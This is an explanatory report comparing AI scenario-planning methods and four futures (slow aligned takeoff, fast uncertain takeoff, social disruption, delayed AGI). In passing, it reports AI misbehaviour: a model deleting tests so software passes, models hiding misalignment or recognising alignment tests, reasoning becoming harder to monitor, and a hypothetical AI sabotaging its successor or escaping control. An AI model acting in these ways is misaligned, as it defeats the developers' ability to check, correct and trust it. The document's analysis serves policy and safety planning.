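# Scenario planning for AI transitions: slow aligned takeoff, fast uncertain takeoff, social disruption and delayed AGI compared

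## What is scenario planning, and why use it for AI?

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners write several internally consistent accounts of how the coming years could go, then check how a proposed plan would fare in each. Armed forces, companies and governments have used the method for decades, mostly for commitments that take many years to produce results. Economists and policy researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. Experts disagree about when AI will match people at most intellectual work, how quickly it will improve after that, and whether people will keep control of it.

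### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median answer was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the previous survey, the same question had produced the year 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. The 2047 date can eventually be checked against what happens.

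A scenario is an account of one way the future could go, and planners use it to test plans without claiming that it will come true. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, applied the method to AI in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Korinek's later lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (JVI, 2024), list three paths. In the first, AI lifts productivity much as the internet did; in the second, it advances gradually to human level over two decades; and in the third, it reaches human level in three to five years. Korinek gives each path more than a 10 percent chance. That threshold excludes remote possibilities, but the main task is to work out how each path would affect growth and wages. According to the editor's letter in the same issue as the 2023 article, governments should prepare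 reforms for all the paths and revise them as events unfold.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario planning began in the United States and France at about the same time. In the United States, it goes back to Herman Kahn, who joined RAND in 1947, when it was the research arm of the US Air Force. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that theory counted for more there than a general's experience, because nobody had ever fought the kind of war RAND was planning for. Kahn wrote stories about the future as if people living in it had written them, and called them scenarios. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, the Americans came to attach probabilities to their scenarios, while the French cared more about which future people ought to want. Planners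 at Royal Dutch Shell, the oil company that made the method famous, required only that a scenario be plausible.

Shell had good reason to look for a new approach, because its computerised planning system, introduced in 1965, covered six years and assumed that demand for oil would keep growing. In 1967 two of its planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn had founded in 1961. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson, who has worked through Wack's papers, describes the two worlds that came out of the exercise: a harmonious one of free trade, and a tense one of protectionism and state control in which the big oil companies declined and disappeared.

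Over the next few years Shell's planners asked what the government of each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, which made higher prices more attractive than higher output. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, calls such things "predetermined elements" and compares them to a flood on the Ganges. Once heavy rain has fallen on the upper river, anyone can predict which towns downstream will be under water and on roughly which day. The planners still didn't know when the producers would act or how everyone else would respond.

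In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply broke down in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In the other, oil stayed plentiful, and the planners spelled out what this would require. One version needed three miracles: huge finds in every oil region at once, producer governments willing to deplete their reserves to suit foreign consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Many managers had unknowingly been assuming something close to this.

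The shock came in October 1973, with a war in the Middle East and an Arab oil embargo. The price of oil rose about fourfold within weeks, according to *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023). Shell's planners had the mechanism right but were off by about two years on the date.

Business schools have often retold the story, usually as one of foresight rewarded, and the method spread quickly. By 1981, Phadnis (2017) reports, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. But the evidence suggests that the scenarios had less influence at Shell than the usual story implies. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Cabanes and colleagues describe the clearest case of one that did. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, wanted to build more equipment for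 turning heavy fuels into light ones such as petrol, because customers could replace only the heavy fuels with coal or gas. The equipment was very expensive and made sense only if oil prices rose. The scenarios gave Choufoer an argument for building it, and when prices jumped the policy paid off handsomely.

Angela Wilkinson, who had worked on Shell's scenario team, and Roland Kupers, a former senior executive there, had no obvious motive to play the method down. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Andersson mentions that BP, a competitor, had also foreseen producers restricting supply. She is generally sceptical of the legend, and argues that the scenarios also helped Shell persuade governments and the public that a world led by multinational oil companies was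 desirable.

The Shell case suggests that managers who have already thought through a mechanism can move quickly when it starts to operate. It is weak evidence that scenarios help anyone predict, and it cannot show that they raise profits, because it is one company's history, told largely by its own people. Vecchiato studied Shell's later entry into Russia and similarly found that scenarios had helped managers notice and respond to changes that the scenarios did not contain.

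### Risk and deep uncertainty

Wack was puzzled at first that Shell's managers did not know what to do with scenarios, since they regularly staked $5 million or $50 million on a well without knowing whether there was oil underneath. But in drilling, they had geological theory and records from similar rock formations to guide them, and they could spread money over many wells. They had nothing comparable to help them judge what the Saudi government would do.

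The economist Frank Knight drew this line in 1921. Risk, in Knight's sense, is the kind of not-knowing to which people can attach reliable probabilities, as a driller or an insurer does. Where they cannot, Knight spoke of uncertainty. The now common term "deep uncertainty" has a more exact definition, from Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study they wrote for RAND in 2003. A decision is deeply uncertain, in their sense, if the experts cannot answer at least one of the following questions, or if the people who must decide give conflicting answers to it:

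- which model correctly describes how the parts of the system affect each other
- what probabilities to give the key variables in the model
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI meets all three conditions. On the model, Sarma and colleagues discuss Tom Davidson's 2023 attempt to calculate what happens once AI systems start doing AI research. The answer depends largely on how fast AI can take over from human researchers, and experts disagree about that. On probabilities, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. On values, an official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still disagree about how much innovation to give up for a little more security.

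The textbook way to choose between plans is to list each plan's possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the plan with the highest total. If planners cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the list of outcomes, they cannot do this calculation. They can still ask which plans would do tolerably well in all of several futures, and they need scenarios to describe those futures.

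### What the AI terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive work at or above the level of skilled people. There are many rival definitions. Sarma and colleagues use a similar one centred on economically valuable work. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human experts in virtually every cognitive task, and others look for the ability to automate AI research. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended dramatically different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive domain.

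An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and stays under human control. Alignment is separate from ability. For example, an AI that a programmer asks to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests. It is able enough to find this shortcut, but it isn't doing what the programmer intended. A more capable system with the same fault would do more damage.

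Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People argue about its speed, and they sometimes talk past each other because there are two ways to measure it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by elapsed time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Today "slow" generally means years and "fast" means months or less, so a takeoff lasting several months would usually be called fast now but is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

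Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year, so doubling takes more than twenty years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean several years of growth at about six times the usual rate, which would serve as a warning that faster growth may follow.

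The two measures can give different results. An AI might go from human level to far beyond it in three months inside one company's data centre while factories, hospitals and courts carried on as before. That takeoff would be fast in calendar time, but if economic output never doubled within a year, Christiano's test could not classify it as fast or slow.

The example also shows why it helps to keep three dates separate, as Sarma and colleagues do. Capability arrives when a system can first do something, probably inside the firm that built it. Deployment comes when people build that ability into widely used products and ordinary work. Social transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Years can pass between these dates. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose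 across manufacturing. AI may well move faster, since software travels over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Planners need to respond differently to each of the three dates. A system that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous from the day it exists, so the timing of safety measures has to depend on what AI systems can do. Planners can usually wait for evidence from the labour market before changing policy on jobs and schools.

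### Four scenarios, and the case for using them

Four scenarios cover much of what people hope for and worry about. In a *slow aligned takeoff*, AGI arrives, improves over years and stays under human control. Laws, schools and employers keep up.

A *fast uncertain takeoff* begins when AI systems take over the work of AI research, and capability then jumps within months. Nobody has any assurance in advance that the new systems are under control.

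*Social disruption* is a future in which AI stays technically controllable but still does harm, because it changes jobs, politics and trust faster than institutions can adapt.

In the *delayed AGI* scenario, AGI does not arrive within the planning period, whether for technical, economic or political reasons or because chips or electricity run short. Existing AI keeps spreading in the meantime.

Many possible futures fall outside these four scenarios. A fast takeoff could go well, a slow one could still escape human control, and a country could suffer severe social disruption during a long delay in AGI.

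Sarma and colleagues think planners should ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures, rather than when AGI will arrive. Similarly, military planners may disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare a response anyway because the war is plausible and the consequences of being unprepared are severe. AGI forecasts are also a poor foundation for a single plan, since hardly any can be checked yet and nobody knows which forecasters to trust. And an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance.

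Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues think some of the inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have real predictive value, and a planner with a limited budget needs some idea of which futures deserve the most money. They also concede that much of the preparation they recommend could come too late if AGI is only one to four years away, as some leaders of AI companies were then saying.

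However, they largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue along the present path. They call another "AI winter" (a long slump in research like those of earlier decades) plausible but don't develop it as a scenario, so anyone who takes their advice about preparing for a range of futures will have to add it.

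## How is a set of AI scenarios built?

A planner who writes down only the futures that come to mind will probably leave out something important, as Sarma and colleagues left out an AI winter. More systematic methods reduce that risk, and four of them recur in work on AI: crossing two uncertainties in a grid, combining many uncertainties and removing the contradictory combinations, describing one future in detail, and working backwards from an imagined failure.

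Grids and combinations both start with a list of critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important to the outcome and highly uncertain in their course. British officials wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. The experts they consulted were confident that the leading models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. These developments mattered a great deal but weren't in much doubt, so the officials made them part of the background of every scenario. The scenarios differed in factors nobody could predict, such as how capable AI would be by 2030.

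### The two-axis grid

The simplest method takes about half a day. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science's manual, at least eight to twelve people start with ten or more critical uncertainties. They draw each one as a line between two opposite outcomes. For productivity, the ends might be high, steady growth and low, fluctuating growth. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and pick the most important line from each. They cross these two lines at right angles to make four boxes, one for each scenario. They then describe work, politics and daily life in each box and give it a name. Facilitators have to stop participants from giving attractive names only to the futures they prefer.

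The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a straightforward example that combines two axes: whether AI progress is incremental or exponential, and whether workers with AI skills are widespread or scarce. Exponential progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if those workers are widespread and "The Age of Displacement" if they are scarce. Incremental progress leads to "Co-Pilot Economy" and "Stalled Progress" respectively. An executive can quickly understand all four scenarios and see why training matters at either speed.

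The two axes have to be independent. Suppose a group chose AI capability and AI adoption as its axes. If people generally adopt AI more as it improves, it would be hard to write believable stories for two of the four boxes (highly capable AI that hardly anyone uses, and poor AI that everyone uses), and the grid would effectively have only one axis.

Even a well-chosen grid varies only two things. Neither of the Forum's axes concerns whether people keep control of AI, so the grid has no box for losing control. That may be acceptable for a company planning its hiring, but it would be a serious gap for a government using the same grid to plan its whole AI policy.

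### Combining many uncertainties

Morphological analysis can be used with more than two factors. Planners list the possible states of each factor, form every combination, and remove those whose states contradict each other. If the factors are yes-or-no, each additional one doubles the number of combinations, so two factors give 4, five give 32 and nine give 512.

Planners can compare the factors in pairs, because 512 futures are too many to consider carefully one at a time. If they decide that "yes" on one factor cannot go with "no" on another, they can delete every combination that contains that pair of answers, which is a quarter of the total. Nine factors form 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of answers, so 144 judgements cover all 512 combinations.

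The Government Office for Science did this in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. Research and workshops produced 27 smaller uncertainties, which the team clustered into five critical ones:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how much people and businesses use it
- how far countries cooperate.

For each of five uncertainties, the team described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The outcomes for capability, for example, range from AI that improves gradually and works under human oversight to an early form of AGI that acts without human input and can set its own goals. The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the five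 winners became the scenarios.

A consistency test can only show that a future is coherent, so the experts had to vote on which of the 13 coherent futures were worth a minister's time. They chose for diversity and interest, which are reasonable but subjective criteria.

The officials admitted that two extremes per factor were unrealistic, and they scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores make the set's gaps easy to see. For example, no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. A policy that works only when countries cooperate closely would therefore look bad in all five scenarios, and nobody could tell from them how well it might work if countries did cooperate closely.

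The Government Office for Science's new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, has six critical uncertainties instead of five because the team separated the loss of jobs to AI from the adoption of AI. Adoption can happen without job losses. For example, a hospital might use AI in every department and still hire more nurses.

The team scored all six uncertainties from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026. The six scores allow 15,625 combinations, too many to examine one by one, so the five scenarios follow three technological paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Scenarios on the same path differ in the other uncertainties. For example, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open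 Frontier, anyone can download models that are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals use them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. The team dropped public backlash because it would matter mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international agreement. It also dropped job losses because they would be a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes.

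The team defined each of the nine precisely enough to be answered yes or no. Automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents can make the entire research process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way. Powerful open models count as a yes if the public can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A multilateral safety agreement requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to bind themselves to restrict the development of the most powerful models.

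Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, and the Centre published four of the rules it used to cut them down:

- An arms race between the United States and China does not occur without automated AI research, because governments wouldn't see enough at stake.
- Without automated AI research, the alignment of very powerful systems is not a critical concern.
- One developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone else while the United States is only narrowly ahead of China, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
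- The set leaves out powerful open models that cause no large-scale misuse.

Together these rules leave 210 combinations. The Centre may have applied other rules, but much of the rest of the work clearly required judgement. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, and kept a variation as a separate story only if it would change the decisions policymakers faced.

The last of the four rules shows how much the team's priorities shaped the set. The Centre left out harmless open models because misuse was more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because it thought such models were unlikely. That makes sense for a team looking for dangers, but a planner who relied on the rule couldn't fairly weigh the benefits of open models against the risks.

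Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the set. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long stand-off, so the team added a second ending. The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five core scenarios with two endings each. To help readers navigate a set built from nine factors, the Centre places the scenarios on a simple chart of the speed of progress against how concentrated development is, and warns that their positions are approximate.

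### Varying the pace of progress alone

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set of scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The four scenarios differ essentially only in how far AI advances by 2030. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends.

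Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario in much more detail than one axis would suggest. One measure is the length of the software tasks that AI completes at least half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In mid-2030 that length is 4 hours if progress stalls and 24 days if it continues. If progress accelerates, with each doubling of task length taking 10 percent less time than the one before, it is more than a month. They also score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Eight variants allow for uneven progress. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems reason well but can't reliably learn anything new after training.

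This is useful to someone who wants to know what AI might be able to do in a given job. But the scenarios leave open whether AI stays under control and whether institutions cope, so planners have to add those questions themselves. The stalled scenario was also out of date on software when the OECD paper appeared. That month, according to the Government Office for Science, the leading models were already completing 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate.

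### One future in detail

Other writers have followed a single future in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, did this in 2021 with a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In this method, the writer starts from the present, works out what companies and governments would plausibly do next, and uses the results as the starting conditions for the following year.

Writing a scenario as a detailed narrative exposes gaps in its causal story. A writer can put "AI escapes human control" in a box on a grid without explaining how it happens. In a narrative, the writer has to explain which system escapes, who built it, why nobody noticed and what it does the next day. Readers can then object to a particular step.

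*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, raises objections of this kind. One, which researchers can test, concerns a single step in *AI 2027*, a narrative by the AI Futures Project in which each AI system helps to build and align the next until one deliberately makes its successor less trustworthy. The essay's author finds this much more realistic than stories that depend on a sudden leap in ability, but less likely than it once seemed. Current models do misbehave, but their failures usually relate to the task they were given, and a model that betrays its developers in this way would need to pursue a hidden goal of its own.

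A long story is unlikely to come true in full, even if each step is convincing. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. A planner who prepares only for that story is relying on every step happening. Narratives are more useful alongside a broader method. The Centre for Future Generations took ideas for its parameters, including the availability of computing power, from Kokotajlo's story, and later wrote its own scenarios year by year. Scenarios that began the same way shared an opening until an event separated them, so readers could see where they diverged.

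### Working backwards from failure

Planners can also work backwards by assuming that things have gone badly wrong and asking how it happened. Managers often call this a premortem. People who are reluctant to criticise a plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

The Windows on Theory essay begins this way, with a scenario in which the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. The author identifies several kinds of causes. People might use AI to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or make a biological weapon. AI systems might escape control. A small group might use AI to take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might gain power over democratic ones. The author guesses, though, that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures accumulate without a single cause.

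The exercise is especially good at revealing remedies that conflict. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users might make it harder to design a weapon, but it would also concentrate power by giving those users an advantage over everyone else. It could also weaken security. A small hospital that can't afford round-the-clock security staff could use AI agents to install software updates and watch for intruders, but only if it has access to them. A planner who studied only one kind of failure would probably miss these trade-offs.

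A complete set of scenarios includes successes as well as failures, so that people can also plan how to benefit if AI goes well. *The Futures Toolkit* describes the opposite exercise, backcasting, in which people work backwards from a future they want. In a quick version, one group builds a timeline forwards from the present while another builds one backwards from the goal, without looking at each other's work. Comparing the two timelines helps them find the main decision points.

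### Deriving the four scenarios

Slow aligned takeoff, fast uncertain takeoff, social disruption and delayed AGI come out of a small morphological analysis with four yes-or-no questions:

- Does AGI arrive within the planning period?
- Is takeoff slow, lasting years rather than months?
- Are the systems under control?
- Do institutions absorb the effects?

Four questions give 16 combinations.

In eight of them, AGI doesn't arrive, so takeoff speed and control of AGI don't apply, and only the question about institutions still matters. If institutions absorb the effects of the AI that does exist, the result is delayed AGI. If they don't, the result fits both delayed AGI and social disruption. For planning purposes it belongs with social disruption, because the urgent problems would be jobs, politics and trust.

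Another four combinations have AGI and a fast takeoff. They differ in whether the systems are under control and whether institutions cope. But nobody could know beforehand whether the systems would be under control, and there would be only months to find out. The four therefore form a single scenario, fast uncertain takeoff, which includes futures that turn out well.

The last four have AGI and a slow takeoff. If the systems are under control, the result is slow aligned takeoff when institutions absorb the effects and social disruption when they don't.

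| AGI arrives? | Takeoff slow? | Under control? | Effects absorbed? | Combinations | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Drops out | Drops out | Yes | 4 | Delayed AGI |
| No | Drops out | Drops out | No | 4 | Social disruption |
| Yes | No | Unknown in advance | Yes or no | 4 | Fast uncertain takeoff |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Slow aligned takeoff |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Social disruption |
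| Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no | 2 | None |

None of the four scenarios covers the two combinations in the bottom row, where AI improves over several years and people lose control of it anyway. Such a future is plausible. The Windows on Theory author thinks that as AI takes over more of AI research, misalignment will probably either shrink or grow from one generation of systems to the next. If it grew slowly, people could lose control without a sudden jump in capability to warn them. A planner can write a fifth scenario for this, or at least check that any preparation for losing control would also work if it happened gradually.

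The question about control also doesn't specify who controls the AI. AI that obeys a small group using it to dismantle a democracy is under control in the technical sense. Such a future counts as social disruption because the institutions that should have restrained the group have failed.

The number of combinations behind a scenario doesn't indicate how probable it is. Social disruption has five of the 16 and slow aligned takeoff has one because of how the questions divide up the possibilities.

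### How the published sets line up

The match with the published sets is rough, since their authors asked different questions.

| Published set | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, written 2023 | None | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge; Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce; AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
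| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Augmented Growth | Take-Off | Transformation Economy; Open Frontier | Slow Burn |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Diplomacy (ending: Licensed Utopia) | Take-off; Arms Race | Big AI; Plateau (ending: Decentralised mayhem) | Plateau (ending: A bright winter) |
| Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD, 2026 | Progress Continues (pace only) | Progress Accelerates (pace only) | None | Progress Stalls; Progress Slows (both pace only) |
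| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Supercharged Progress (in part) | None | The Age of Displacement; Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

Some of these placements are debatable. The 2023 British set has no axis for the speed of takeoff, so its two scenarios with very advanced AI could equally belong in the gap, where control fails slowly. "Unstable Pause", the other ending of the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, doesn't fit naturally anywhere, because the pause could lead to an arms race or a takeoff.

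All five sets include a future in which AI falls short of AGI, although the OECD's scenarios leave open how well society copes with it. Slow aligned takeoff has weaker support in these sets. In the World Economic Forum's nearest equivalent, safety nets struggle to keep up, and the OECD's covers only the pace of progress. The 2023 British set has no equivalent because officials deliberately left out largely benign futures.

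### Keeping the planner's own choices out

The officials left those futures out so that they could use the scenarios to test government policy. For example, a ministry deciding whether to pay for a national retraining programme can't test it in a scenario that already assumes the programme succeeds. In a scenario with no new government action, officials can add the programme, then try wage insurance instead, and compare the results. Under a related rule in *The Futures Toolkit*, participants mustn't change a scenario to make a policy work better.

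Both British sets therefore leave out new policies from the UK government. This made the 2023 set rather bleak, since most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The officials acknowledged that a real government would act before 2030. For the 2026 set, they added the Augmented Growth scenario to show more of the opportunities and balance the risks. In that scenario, allied countries agree on safety standards for AI. Britain is presumably one of them, so the scenario may include some of the UK government's own choices after all.

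The problem is small for Britain, which on its own has limited influence over how AI develops. Its officials can treat a race between the United States and China as largely outside their control, but American officials can't. Under the Centre for Future Generations' definition, an escalating rivalry requires both governments to launch projects worth more than $10 billion to outpace each other. A multilateral safety agreement requires an American signature. Both outcomes depend partly on American decisions, and a scenario that presents the race as given may lead US officials to believe they have no choice but to join it.

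A leading AI laboratory has the same difficulty with the speed of takeoff. Its managers decide how much research to hand over to AI, how long to test each system before using it to build the next, and how much to spend on alignment. If they remove all their decisions from a fast takeoff scenario, little of the scenario may remain.

Backcasting offers a partial solution, in which participants score each critical event 1 if it is wholly within their control, 2 if it is partly so and 3 if it is wholly outside. A superpower or a laboratory could score the events in its own scenarios the same way. Events that score 1 belong on the list of options to test. Where an event scores 2, planners can separate their own move from other people's responses. American officials might write one scenario in which China slows its AI programme if the United States does, and another in which China carries on regardless,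 and then test an American slowdown in both. A laboratory could ask whether its competitors would match a longer testing period or use the time to overtake it. Some technical questions would score 3 even for the laboratory, because its managers can decide how much to spend on keeping AI under control but not whether the methods will work.

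## What would a slow aligned takeoff require?

A slow aligned takeoff would require four conditions. Progress must be continuous, with no leap that takes everyone by surprise. Companies must release each advance and see how it behaves before they build the next. Alignment methods must improve as fast as the systems do. Competition must not force companies to be less careful. If it does, it can undermine the other three conditions, because a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to shorten its testing, keep its best system to itself and hand research over to AI sooner.

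### Continuous progress can still be fast

Progress in software has been fairly continuous so far. In March 2024, leading models could complete 4-minute tasks with a 50 percent success rate. Nearly two years later, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate, according to data the Government Office for Science takes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Task length therefore grew 180-fold, doubling roughly every three months. If that trend continued while a government spent two years passing a law, the tasks would become about 250 times longer. Continuous progress therefore gives useful warning only to people who can act within months.

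The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, makes the same distinction in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). The group tends to expect a smooth "intelligence explosion" lasting months or years, in which AI does AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. A takeoff that lasts years therefore probably needs both smooth progress and something to slow it down, which could be a chip shortage or a political decision.

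### Learning from each release

People outside AI companies can learn only from the systems they can see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, complains in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. If a company uses its best model mainly for its own research, the public may see that model only after it has helped build a successor. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information on how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts could at least follow the trend.

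Releasing a system also reveals only some of its faults. Luisa Rodriguez asked why developers couldn't keep fixing problems as they appeared, as OpenAI presumably would after the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo answered that a capable, misaligned system might realise this and hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. If so, years of trouble-free use would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

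### Whether alignment keeps pace

The research from 2026 is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. The training had carried over from giving advice to acting. Alignment depends on this kind of transfer because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. When the researchers instead trained the models on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but results on separate audits did not.

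Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training carry over well but developers can't yet rely on this.

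Developers also need to tell when training has failed, and this is getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. In 96 percent of cases, an early version of one new Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment test. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, its developers learn little about how it would act elsewhere.

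This suggests that developers are becoming less able to check their work as the models improve. That doesn't mean alignment will fail, but it is a bad sign for a scenario that depends on catching problems early. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. A company in a close race may not feel able to do that.

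### Competition

Many people at leading AI companies doubt that competition will leave enough time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI building the next AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

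The usual objection to a slow takeoff is that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run. The advantage could shrink if chip export controls failed, a possibility Parrack discusses.

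Even a firm domestic rule might not delay a takeoff by much. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

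### Augmented Growth

The British Augmented Growth scenario reaches a good outcome through adaptation and shared standards. By 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker does and completes some projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. People still direct teams of AI agents and review their output, partly because law and custom require it and partly because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

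The scenario scores 5 out of 5 for security, but only after dangerous incidents pushed developers to improve their safety work and allied governments to adopt shared standards. It therefore requires accidents serious enough to change policy but mild enough to recover from. Compliance beyond those allies is only partial, and some countries may be cheating.

AI progress is slow in this scenario largely because computing power and good data are scarce. These shortages limit the gains from AI agents, which carry out a large part of AI research. New power stations and chip factories would ease these limits. The scenario also covers only the beginning of a takeoff, since its AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and is far better than experts only in fields such as software and mathematics. The officials warn that there is no guarantee AI will stay safe or keep complementing workers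 through the 2030s.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes a much faster underlying trend, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay it, and it arrives in 2040. The group calls the deal Plan A.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would control the supply of new ones and use sales records to find the old ones, expecting to locate about 98.5 percent. The chips would go into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect, so neither government would have to trust the other. Companies would also have to publish their AI research, which would let outsiders check it and help other firms and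 countries catch up.

In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They then pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Because these AIs may be misaligned, they work inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies monitor them.

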